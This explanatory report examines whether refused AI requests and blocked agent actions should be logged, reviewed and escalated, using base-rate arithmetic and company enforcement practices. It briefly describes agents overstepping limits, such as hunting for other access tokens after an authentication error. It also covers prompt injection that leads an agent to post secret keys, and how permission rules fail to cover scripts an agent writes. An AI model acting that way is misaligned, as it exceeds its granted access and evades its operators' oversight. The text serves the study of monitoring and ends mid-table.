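# Treating refused harmful requests and blocked actions as evidence to be logged and escalated

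## What are refusals and blocked actions, and what could they be evidence of?

A refusal is a reply in which an AI model declines all or part of a request. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, and a blocked action is a step the agent tried to take but a rule or filter around it stopped. Companies that build or run these systems have to decide whether to record such events and whether anyone should review the records. Either event might indicate attempted misuse by the user, misbehavior by the model, or neither.

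Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make a pipe bomb, and the chatbot refuses. Now suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to find out why a program cannot reach its database, and the software stops the agent when it tries to open a password file that the programmer had put off limits. Neither incident causes any harm. The refused request is evidence about the user, who may be planning an attack or writing a thriller. The attempt to open the password file is evidence about the model, and perhaps not about the programmer, who never asked for the passwords.

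### Where a stop can occur, and what it leaves behind

The model may decline in its own words, in which case the refusal is ordinary text. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers who build on its Claude models, lists such replies as standard responses, with no label to set them apart. Anyone who wants to count them has to search the conversations for refusal phrases or have another model classify them, and will get some wrong.

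A classifier, meaning a model that sorts messages into classes such as harmful and harmless, can also stop an answer. On Anthropic's service, the answer then breaks off with the label "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" and a line of explanation. The service reports these events as successful responses, so monitoring software that looks only for errors will miss them. Under Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models, by contrast, a request that a filter blocks fails with an error code such as "safety" or "jailbreak" (an attempt to get around the safeguards). The filter acts on how likely the content is to be unsafe, not on how severe the harm would be. In Google's example, "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes the worse injury. A reviewer who started with the highest-scoring blocks would therefore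 not necessarily see the most dangerous requests first.

A model working as an agent acts through other software, which can block what it tries to do. It makes a tool call each time it tries to run a command or open a file. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a programmer can write a rule that denies access to a secrets file. Anthropic stresses in its guide to permissions that the program enforces this rule, not the model. The rule doesn't stop a script the agent writes from opening the file, but a sandbox does, because it confines every process at the operating system level. The wording of a rule also determines whether there will be any evidence to collect. Under a rule that forbids only certain uses of a tool, the software blocks the agent when it tries one, but a rule that forbids the tool altogether removes it from the model's view, so no attempt occurs.

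Companies that turn on monitoring get a record of each stopped tool call. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, the record includes the tool's name, the decision ("accept" or "reject") and the source of the decision. The source "config" covers project settings, personal rules, company policy and several other things, without showing which of them applied. It also covers cases where the permission prompt failed, so some rejections in the log are software faults. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, keeps a similar record. According to *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (2026), it records whether each decision was approved, denied or aborted, and whether the configuration or the user made it.

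### What "treating it as evidence" can mean

The mildest response is to count refusals and blocks. A company can record that a user was refused four times this week, or that an agent was blocked six times in one session, without storing what anyone asked. Storing the content is a separate choice. Claude Code leaves the text of a rejected command out of the record unless the customer turns it on, so by default a reviewer can see that the software stopped something but not what it was. In either case, the company has only a log, and nobody has to review it.

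An automated system flags a conversation as possibly harmful, and the flag becomes an alert once it reaches someone expected to act on it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who read the flagged exchange and the surrounding conversation. They may dismiss the flag, find a violation, or escalate the case, which means passing it on for a more detailed review.

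Other steps affect the user directly. The company can restrict or close the account, or refer the user to the police, which OpenAI reserves for an imminent and credible risk of harm to others. Because a police visit can't be undone the way an account closure can be reversed on appeal, an argument that justifies keeping a count may fall well short of justifying a referral. People who disagree about whether refusals are "evidence" sometimes have different responses in mind.

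The later steps differ for blocked actions, because the model has no account to close. Whoever runs the agent can pause it, tighten its permissions, or report the behaviour to the developer, who can look for the same fault elsewhere and retrain the model. Claude Code has a small automatic version of this in its auto mode, where a classifier approves or blocks actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the program stops the agent and hands the decision to a human after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

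### Misuse, misbehaviour and the innocent explanations

A refusal may be evidence that the user is attempting misuse. But people ask about violence for historical, educational or preventive reasons, as OpenAI notes, and they also bring it up in fiction or because something in the news has frightened them. A security tester may be paid to ask for attack code, or the model may have misread a harmless question. Two refusals seconds apart can look like persistence but may come from one question, because Anthropic advises developers to have their software automatically resend a refused request to another Claude model. Refusals can also result from problems in a developer's own prompts, and Anthropic tells developers to monitor how often refusals occur to find those problems.

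A blocked action is primarily evidence about the model. Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might attempt something dangerous. The agent may be overeager and take more initiative than the user would approve. It may make an honest mistake, such as mistaking a shared resource for a disposable test copy. It may be following instructions that an attacker planted in a file or web page, which is called prompt injection. Or the model may be misaligned and pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote that it did not currently see this in practice. Overeagerness is also a fault in the model, but it is much less alarming than misalignment.

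It is hard to tell from the block alone which of these explanations is right. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent met an authentication error partway through a task and began to search configuration files for other access tokens. Out of context that looks like theft, but an overeager agent trying to help would do the same. Prompt injection is no easier to recognise, because the classifier in auto mode receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but none of the material the agent has read. If the agent follows a planted note and posts secret keys to a web address, the classifier receives the command to post them but not the note. The agent may also have been following its user's instructions, in which case the block is evidence about the user, much as a refusal would be. Reviewers cannot check this if the log leaves out those instructions.

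Blocks are also common. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included at least one, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The same article describes a block inside Anthropic that stopped an agent's queued deletions, which would have torn down training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs. A log can record both a routine block and one like that as a rejected command.

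### How to measure a signal

Four terms describe how well any such signal separates harmful cases from harmless ones. In an example with invented counts, a service has 10,000 users, 100 of whom mean harm, and a system flags users based on their refused requests.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who mean harm | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless users | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

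The base rate is the share of all users who are harmful, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Recall is the share of harmful users the system flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless users it flags, here 198 of 9,900, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged users who are harmful, here 80 of 278, or about 29%.

This hypothetical system flags only one harmless user in fifty, but about 71% of its flags fall on harmless users because they far outnumber harmful ones. People easily mistake the false positive rate (here 2%) for the share of flags that are wrong (here about 71%).

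Published results often include only some of these numbers. When Anthropic tested the auto mode classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of benign actions, which is its false positive rate. It let through 17% of a rather small sample of 52 overeager actions, so its recall was 83%. These figures aren't enough to calculate precision, which also depends on how often agents attempt such actions in ordinary work. The 52 cases can't be used to estimate that rate because Anthropic chose them for being dangerous.

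### Four kinds of alert

Computer security teams had this problem long before chatbots did, and they have found that they need more labels for an alert than "right" and "wrong". *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a study of the security team's alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois, uses four. In a true attack, the attacker got in or did damage, while in an attack attempt the attacker tried and failed. A benign trigger is an alert that fired correctly on the kind of event it was built to catch, but the event has a legitimate explanation. An example is an alert about a weak encryption key on a machine that is about to be retired. A false positive is an alert about harmless activity that the system mistook for an attack.

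Between December 2020 and July 2022, the centre's network monitoring produced 14.4 million alerts. Of these, 0.01% were true attacks, at least 27% were attack attempts and 49% were benign triggers. The researchers could not classify the remaining 24%, some of which were probably false positives. These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network, and the proportions elsewhere may well differ.

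The categories carry over to chatbots fairly well. If someone planning an attack asks for bomb instructions and is refused, that is an attack attempt. If a novelist asks for the same instructions and the model refuses, as its policy requires, that is a benign trigger. If a model refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer process, that is a false positive. A refused request is not a true attack, because the refusal worked, unless the same person got the answer some other way. The difference between benign triggers and false positives matters in practice because a better classifier would fix the misreading of the frozen process request, but no classifier can distinguish the novelist from the attacker by the request's text alone if both would type the same words.

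*ADR* (2026), which describes a system for monitoring AI agents inside a company, reports that analysts judged 34% of the alerts they received to be true positives, 17% to be true but not malicious, and 49% to be false positives. The non-malicious ones came mainly from the company's own security testers. The alerts had already passed through automated screening, so they should contain a higher share of real problems than a raw log of blocked actions would. The most common true positive was an exposed credential, which can occur without an attacker.

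### The argument over logging

One argument for logging is that a refusal doesn't change a person's intent. Someone who wants bomb instructions in order to use them can try other words or another company's model. In November 2021 an attacker broke into a database server at the Illinois centre. When Yang and colleagues searched that year's connection records for the attacker's address, they found that the attacker had scanned at least 175 of the centre's machines, including that server, on five separate days about a month earlier. Each scan had raised an alert. Without the stored records, nobody could have linked the scans to the break-in. But the centre was receiving about 25,000 alerts a day, and the researchers thought these five were too weak to attract attention. The episode therefore supports keeping records to look back on more than it supports sending every failed attempt to a reviewer.

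Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* that a filter judging each message separately cannot detect when a user repeatedly sends near-copies of a request the model already refused. They call this repetition a strong indicator of an attempt to get past the model's safeguards, but their position paper does not measure how strong it is. They also accept that a legitimate complex instruction can be indistinguishable from a malicious one, so any detector must trade false alarms against misses.

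The case against logging is that the refusal or permission rule has already prevented the harm, and reviewing refused requests takes time away from requests that got through. On this view, most of what gets stopped is innocent, and every stored conversation reduces someone's privacy. Someone who asks about violence out of fear may stop asking if they know the company keeps refused questions. A log of refusals and blocks also over-represents clumsy attempts, since a harmful request that is worded well enough is never refused. The Illinois data show the same weakness. Four of the eleven successful attacks in the years that the alert data cover were undetectable from the network alerts, and on the day of the database break-in no alert fired until the attacker was already inside and using the server to scan other machines.

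## What do AI companies do with refused requests today?

OpenAI and Anthropic monitor what people ask their models and warn, restrict or ban users over it. They mostly react to the request, not the refusal. Detection systems separate from the chatbot scan the conversation, so a user could in principle get a warning for a request the model answered and none for one it refused. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI announced two partial exceptions, one for chats fixated on violence and one for requests for child abuse material. In both, a stopped conversation can lead OpenAI to pause the account.

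### A flagged conversation at OpenAI

If someone asks ChatGPT how to carry a weapon past the guards at a particular courthouse, OpenAI's automated systems analyse the message along with the user's behaviour. OpenAI says these systems include classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with a library of known illegal ones. The classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time, according to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025).

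If one of these systems flags the conversation, it goes to the trained reviewers, who also consider how the user has behaved over time, because an automated system can detect a worrying signal without identifying the intent behind it. The courthouse question might be part of a film script, in which case the reviewer could dismiss the flag or give it a low priority.

If the reviewer finds an offence that warrants a ban, OpenAI disables the account. It may also ban the person's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. Cases with signs of serious real-world harm go to a deeper investigation, where staff rate the risk against structured criteria and can consult mental health and behavioural experts. OpenAI reserves this stage for a limited subset of cases, including those it may refer to the police. Users can appeal a ban. The post describes these steps but doesn't give the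 criteria or the classifier score that triggers a flag, so outsiders can't tell how easily a conversation gets flagged.

OpenAI also sends warnings, and continued violations after a warning can lead to further restrictions or permanent closure. It lists attempts to bypass safety filters and content restrictions among the reasons for a warning. OpenAI's current *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also state that users who circumvent safeguards may lose access. Rewording a refused request until it works could therefore itself be a violation. But people also reword harmless questions that were refused by mistake, and OpenAI does not explain in these rules how it distinguishes the two.

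*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports on a newer measure that will let ChatGPT automatically end a chat when someone seems to be fixating on violence or on seriously hurting another person. If it ends several chats for that reason, OpenAI may pause the user's account for a time. Ending a chat is not quite the same as a refusal, because it closes the whole conversation instead of declining one request.

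The same announcement makes some ordinary refusals less informative about a user's intent. ChatGPT will no longer reconstruct past mass attacks, including which weapons the attacker used and how they got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. It will also stop giving teenagers practical information about weapons and security systems, even when they show no violent intent. These limits will affect history students and worried parents as well as the occasional person planning an attack, so a company that treated such refusals as suspicious would also flag people with harmless reasons for asking.

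### Whether the refusal itself counts

OpenAI does not name refusals among the inputs to its detection, but its list ends with "other monitoring systems", which may or may not include them. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), human experts review material only when a classifier has flagged potential abuse. A refusal that no classifier flagged would not reach a reviewer by that route.

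Anthropic's arrangement is similar, as far as the company describes it. According to its *Our Approach to User Safety*, detection models flag potentially harmful content, and safety filters on users' prompts may then block the response. Any request that such a filter blocks has therefore already been flagged. Claude can also decline a request in its own words without any flag, and the document does not explain whether those refusals feed into Anthropic's monitoring.

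A flag doesn't have to produce a visible refusal either. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, a third-party page that tracks the policy's wording, quotes a clause that lets Anthropic "block or modify model outputs" when the input breaks the rules. A user could get a tamer answer without learning that anything was flagged, and an outsider counting refusals would miss it.

Keeping detection separate from refusal helps protect users from the model's mistakes. If a model wrongly refuses a question about killing a frozen computer process, the user gets a useless answer, but the account isn't flagged unless the classifier makes the same mistake. A separate classifier can also catch harmful requests that the model went along with, which are arguably more urgent. But by the time a model refuses, it has usually processed the conversation up to that point, and it may have reacted to something the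 classifier missed. If nobody checks for refusals without a matching flag, the company loses an easy way to find gaps in its classifier.

### Warnings and stricter filters at Anthropic

Anthropic warns users when it believes their prompts violate its usage policy, according to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*. The warning concerns what the user typed, so users can be warned even if the model refused the request. Users who think a warning is mistaken can write to the company.

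Anthropic may turn on "enhanced safety filters" for users who repeatedly break its rules. These filters make its detection models more sensitive for those users, and Anthropic removes them after a period with few or no violations. This sanction suits weak evidence because it is mild and easy to reverse. A user flagged by mistake keeps their account and only gets more blocked answers.

However, the stricter filters distort any later count of blocks. A more sensitive classifier will usually flag more harmless messages as well as more harmful ones, and Anthropic acknowledges that its safety features produce false positives. Two people who ask the same questions could therefore collect different numbers of blocks because one of them had the stricter filter. If the extra blocks counted as new violations, a few early false positives could keep a harmless user under the stricter filters for a long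 time. Anthropic does not say whether they count. An analyst comparing users' block counts would at least need to know which filter each user had.

### When many people share one account

When the customer is a business, a single account may carry requests from thousands of people. A firm that builds a product on Claude or GPT sends requests through an API, the interface by which one program calls another, and its own customers use the product through that account. Anthropic warns API customers when violations across the whole account reach certain thresholds, so a few abusive end users could trigger a warning even if nobody at the firm made an improper request.

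AI companies usually rely on identifiers to tell a developer's users apart. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that firms assign each user an ID and, if they choose, pass it along with each request. Anthropic asks firms to hash the IDs first, turning them into codes that don't show who the user is. Anthropic can then locate a violation more precisely, and the firm can warn, slow down or suspend the user. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* asks developers to associate every upload with a user and to send "safety identifiers" with supported requests. A developer on Google's Gemini service could use the error codes returned with blocked requests to count them for each user.

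Passing user IDs to Anthropic is optional. Without them, Anthropic cannot tell whether a string of refusals on a business account came from one persistent person or from forty people with one odd question each. It also cannot target sanctions precisely. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that all 60 employees of a firm called Belo lost access to Claude at once. Belo's chief executive complained that the notice mentioned a breach of the usage policy without giving details, and that an online form was the only way to respond. The article does not connect the shutdown to refused requests, but it shows how many bystanders an account-level decision can affect.

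OpenAI says that when it sees a developer's user trying to generate or upload child abuse material, it notifies the developer and gives them a chance to ban the user. It bans the developer only if a pattern of such attempts persists.

### The plan that ChatGPT refused

OpenAI's threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) gives the fullest public account of a refused request and its context. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and who later became prime minister.

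The user already had a six-part plan. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi. They would pose as foreign residents and email Japanese politicians to complain about her stance on immigration. They would use fake social media accounts and real local users to build pressure over the cost of living. They would also accuse her of far-right leanings, stir up anger about American tariffs, and spread cheerful comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

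ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan, and the user paused. At the end of October, the same user came back and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. The report covered five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia. It also named hashtags the operation had launched, including one meaning "right-wing symbiont".

That gave OpenAI's investigators a hashtag to search for, and they found it in small quantities on X, Pixiv and Blogspot from late October, next to memes attacking Takaichi. One X account that used it had spent several days in January insulting a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li and the human rights group Safeguard Defenders. The campaign seems to have failed. The most-viewed meme on Pixiv had 108 views, and the YouTube videos that OpenAI found each had fewer than ten.

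The user's other requests revealed much more, since most of the account's activity was editing periodic reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described 300 operators in one province, thousands of fake accounts and more than a hundred tactics, including forged documents from an American county court and a fake obituary for a living dissident. OpenAI could match some of this to public traces, such as Voice of America's 2023 reporting on the false death notices. It could neither prove nor disprove other claims. OpenAI banned the account.

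A rule of reviewing refusals as investigative leads could have found this operation, but the case doesn't show that it would have. The refused request named a target and laid out the methods, so a reviewer who opened the account because of it would have had good reason to read on. But OpenAI does not reveal how its investigators came to the account. They may have started from the refusal, from a classifier flag on one of the status reports, or from a website the user mentioned, which OpenAI had tied to an earlier Chinese influence operation in 2024.

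If OpenAI had closed the account on the day of the refusal, it would not have received the status report two weeks later and might never have learned that the campaign went ahead. A refusal can be a reason to investigate an account without banning it immediately. The drawback of waiting was that ChatGPT continued to polish the operation's documents.

The findings in this case depended mostly on the stored text. If the log had held only "one refusal, mid-October", no one could have matched the plan's themes to those of the status report or connected either to memes on Pixiv.

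In other cases in the same report, much of the evidence was in requests that ChatGPT carried out, which a log of refusals would leave out. People running a romance scam, probably from Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write advertisements, translate between supervisors and workers, and generate daily reports that estimated how much money to take from each victim. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice. In a second scam, involving fake law firms, the most common use was translating messages to and from the victims.

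### Warnings over requests for child abuse material

OpenAI sanctions users who ask ChatGPT for material that sexualises children, even though ChatGPT refuses the request. It announced the measures on 16 November 2026 in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, saying they were meant to interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. ChatGPT already blocked these requests, as Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026) notes, but it now also shows the user a warning that explains the consequences and directs them to specialist support. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while keeping the support available. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions and eventually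 to account closure or a report to the authorities.

This looks gentler than the rule OpenAI published a year earlier, in September 2025, when it said it reported all such material, including requests as well as uploads, and immediately banned the associated accounts. Under the new steps, a first attempt can lead to a one-day pause. The two rules may cover different conduct, with the warning meant for people who are searching and the immediate ban for people who upload images or make more explicit requests. It isn't clear from either news report which conduct falls under which rule.

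A warning is based on the idea that the person might still stop, while a ban takes the attempt as proof of what someone is. OpenAI wrote the messages with advice from child protection groups, including Protect Children and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation. Another adviser, the University of Tasmania researcher Joel Scanlan, had independently evaluated a trial of such messages. Neither report gives the trial's results. Because the pause is short and the user is told why it happened, a mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken ban would, though the accusation could still greatly distress an innocent person.

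### The published numbers

Anthropic publishes half-yearly counts of bans and appeals in its Transparency Hub. The latest counts show 11.4 million banned accounts between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The earlier rows come from Anthropic (2025) and, for the second half of 2025, Anthropic (2026). The last column is calculated by division.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned, as a share of appeals |
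|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1,450,000 | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11,400,000 | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose almost eightfold from one half-year to the next. Anthropic bans accounts for misuse, but also for breaking its terms of service or using Claude from an unsupported region. The hub does not split the total by reason, so the 11.4 million bans are not a count of people who attempted misuse.

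We can't tell from the appeals how often Anthropic is wrong, either. It overturned 42,000 bans, about 0.4% of the number it imposed in the period, which is best seen as a rough minimum for its mistakes. There were only about 3.5 appeals for every hundred bans. Someone who ran a thousand fake accounts has little reason to contest the bans, and an innocent person may move to another chatbot. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 3% to 11%, which could mean that Anthropic banned people less carefully, that reviewers became more generous, or that a different mix of people appealed.

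OpenAI's European figures also need careful reading. According to its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, the company sorts its moderation actions by type of violation, detection method and type of restriction. It files warnings under suspensions, so a user who was only warned appears in the same category as one who lost access. It also counts each action separately when it takes several over one piece of content, so the number of actions exceeds the number of offending items.

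OpenAI has said that it made more than 200 violence-related referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no baseline for this figure. Without knowing how many cases OpenAI investigated in depth, readers can't tell whether it sends most of its serious cases to the police (200 of 300, say) or very few (200 of 100,000). OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report, on violence prevention, in early 2027.

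The most useful figures so far concern images. OpenAI estimates that its new classifier for child abuse images would flag 48% fewer uploads than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, which would nearly double the share of flags that are correct. Fal, an early partner, reported that its reviewers confirmed 72% of high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. Another early partner, invideo AI, reported that one flag in four led to a ban.

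A refused text request is harder for a reviewer to judge than an image, whose contents are usually visible, because the judgment depends on who is asking and why. To do the same calculation for refusals, an outsider would need to know how many requests the models refused, how many of those a classifier also flagged, and how many of the flags reviewers dismissed. Neither Anthropic's hub nor OpenAI's account of its review process gives those three numbers.

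## How likely is it that a refused request came from someone who means harm?

It's very unlikely on most services, because people with real harmful plans are so rare that even a small rate of mistaken refusals affects far more harmless people than harmful ones. In the invented example worked out here, about one refused account in 1,250 belongs to someone with such a plan. A refusal greatly raises the probability that someone means harm, but that probability is tiny to begin with.

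### Who gets refused

Models refuse people planning attacks, but also novelists, students, security workers, the merely curious, and people whose harmless questions the model misread.

Safety testers produce many refusals. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, the document of test results published with the model, describes two outside firms that tried to get hacking help from the model. Trajectory Labs sent over 6,500 requests in roughly 74 hours, and 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts. If these testers had used ordinary accounts, they would probably have looked like some of the most determined attackers on the service.

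People who only want to measure a model's abilities get refused too. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the company's biology and cybersecurity questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the evaluators reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.

A developer can keep some harmless users from being refused. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Once a security firm moves to Mythos, its staff's harmless requests no longer appear in Fable's refusal log, so the remaining refused requests are slightly more likely to come from someone who means harm. A student or hobbyist working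 alone may find it harder to qualify for Mythos.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers built public test sets such as XSTest and OR-Bench in 2023 and 2024, when models often refused questions that only sounded dangerous. In 2026 they do so much less often. For Fable 5.1's system card, Anthropic tested several models on harmless requests about sensitive subjects and on clearly harmful requests, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It ran each test through the API without a system prompt and again with claude.ai's system prompt.

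| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |

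The website's instructions made all four models handle harmful requests more safely and refuse harmless ones more often. A company that rewrote such instructions could see its refusal log grow even if its users hadn't changed.

The same trade-off appears between models. In coding tests related to cybersecurity, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more legitimate ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, that model helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate of the models tested, but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

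The rates in the table probably understate how often harmless people get refused. Anthropic ran these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, which can stop far more requests than the model declines by itself. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, a commentary on the earlier Fable 5, estimates that about 5% of a user's ordinary queries end up with a weaker model, Opus. This is one commentator's rough estimate, but it is more than eight times the highest refusal rate in the table for Fable 5.

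The other reason is that the harmless set contains only requests that the model ought to answer. It leaves out requests that the policy requires the model to refuse even when the person means no harm, such as a novelist's request for a working bomb recipe. A model could therefore score a perfect 0% and still refuse every novelist who asks for that much detail.

The rates are also per request, while a company usually reviews accounts. At 0.34% per request, someone who asks three harmless but sensitive questions a week has about a 1% chance of at least one refusal that week, if refusals are independent. Most people ask fewer sensitive questions than that, but benign triggers and the production safeguards add to the total. So 1% of harmless accounts a week seems a reasonable figure for an example, though it isn't a measurement.

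### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule gives the probability of harm once a refusal has occurred. Write H for "this account belongs to someone with a harmful plan" and R for "the model refused this account at least once this week". P(H | R) is then the probability of a harmful plan given a refusal, and the rule is:

P(H | R) = P(R | H) × P(H) / P(R)

The same rule holds for harmless accounts:

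P(not H | R) = P(R | not H) × P(not H) / P(R)

Dividing the first line by the second removes P(R), which is convenient because it is the same in both:

P(H | R) / P(not H | R) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(R | H) / P(R | not H)]

The odds that an account is harmful are the probability that it is harmful divided by the probability that it is harmless, so one harmful account for every four harmless ones gives odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times as often refusals happen to harmful accounts as to harmless ones. Multiplying the odds before a refusal by this ratio gives the odds after it.

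A refusal with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds that the requester means harm. The refusals Vals AI reported have a ratio close to 1. If a model refuses nearly every biology question, including harmless ones, a refusal shows that someone asked about biology but almost nothing about why.

### Ten million accounts

Suppose a service has 10 million weekly accounts, 100 of which belong to people with a real plan to cause harm. During the week, the model refuses at least one request from 80 of those 100 accounts and from 1% of the rest.

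Before any refusal, the odds that an account is harmful are 100 to 9,999,900, or about 1 to 100,000. The model refuses 80% of harmful accounts and 1% of harmless ones, so a refusal multiplies those odds by 80, to about 1 to 1,250. In counts, the model refuses 80 harmful accounts and 99,999 harmless ones, so roughly one in 1,250 refused accounts is harmful.

If reviewers spend five minutes on each account that had a request refused, they would need about 8,300 hours a week, which is full-time work for more than 200 people. That is about 104 hours of review for each harmful account among them.

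The next table changes the two rates that matter most. The model refuses 80% of harmful accounts in every row.

| Accounts with a harmful plan | Harmless accounts refused | All accounts refused | Share that are harmful | Review hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 100,079 | 1 in 1,250 | 8,340 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 100,790 | 1 in 126 | 8,400 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 107,900 | 1 in 13.5 | 8,990 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 10,080 | 1 in 126 | 840 |
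| 100 | 0.01% | 1,080 | 1 in 13.5 | 90 |
| 100 | 10% | 1,000,070 | 1 in 12,500 | 83,340 |

Making harmful plans ten times as common improves precision as much as making harmless refusals ten times as rare, but only the second change reduces the reviewers' weekly workload, from 8,340 hours to 840. The false positive rate is also the one a company can change, so it matters more in practice. Recall matters little by comparison. If the model refused all 100 harmful accounts instead of 80, the share of refused accounts that are harmful would rise only from 1 in 1,250 to 1 in 1,000.

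The base rate is harder to find, and it depends on what counts as harm. Plans for mass violence are presumably much rarer than romance scams or stolen passwords, so the first row of the table might suit mass violence and the third row might suit scams and password theft. OpenAI's figure of more than 200 violence-related referrals in a quarter is about 16 a week, from a service far larger than the invented one. But it includes only cases its staff found and judged serious enough to report.

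The example also considers only whether an account has had a request refused, not how many times. Several refusals may provide more evidence about a person's intent than one, depending on how independent the refusals are.

### Rare conditions and intrusion alarms

In 1955 the psychologists Paul Meehl and Albert Rosen pointed out that if a condition is rare enough, a clinician who uses a fairly good test can make more mistakes than one who assumes that nobody has the condition. The same is true of the invented service. A rule that treated every refused account as dangerous would be wrong about 99,999 harmless people and the 20 planners it missed, or 100,019 accounts in total, compared with 100 for a rule that treated every account as harmless.

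A missed attack is much worse than five wasted minutes, but counting mistakes this way treats them as equal. Accuracy is a poor measure for this kind of signal, since a system that never flags anyone would be 99.999% accurate.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the argument to computer security. It starts with the example of a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

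Axelsson then considers a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. It is assumed to produce 1,000,000 audit records (logged events) a day and to suffer two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records. That means 20 in every million records belong to an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusive record and raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms are true. If it catches only 70% of intrusive records at the same false alarm rate, 58% of its alarms are true. But if it raises a false alarm on one harmless record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are true, even if it catches every intrusive record.

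Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is what limits a detector's usefulness, and doubted that real systems could get it down to one in 100,000 while still catching at least half of intrusions. Axelsson acknowledged that the paper's base rate was an assumption, and a different one would change the exact percentages.

For two thirds of the refused accounts in the invented service to be harmful, the model could refuse only 40 harmless accounts a week out of nearly ten million, or about one in 250,000. No developer aims for a rate that low when it trains a model to refuse. A mistaken refusal usually just leaves the user without an answer, so it makes sense to accept many of them to stop one dangerous reply. A threshold chosen this way will catch too many harmless users to be used for deciding whom to suspect.

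### A probe for cyber misuse

A company can run a separate detector instead of relying on refusals, and ask how strongly a flag from it indicates harm. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) describe a probe for Beam, a large language model made by their company, Reflection AI. A probe is a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. This one scores every token (a word or piece of a word) for harm, so it can raise a flag in the middle of a reply.

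The study used traces, which are complete records of a user's session with an AI agent. Another language model divided each trace into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk harmful or harmless under a policy on cyber misuse. The probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks when set to flag at most 5% of benign traces.

The 93.1 rate counts chunks and the 5 rate counts whole traces, so dividing one by the other does not give a likelihood ratio. The probe flags a trace if any one of its chunks scores too high. The likelihood ratios in the last column come from dividing rates that the paper gives in matching units.

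| Unit and setting | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks, looser setting | 93.1% | 10.83% | 8.6 |
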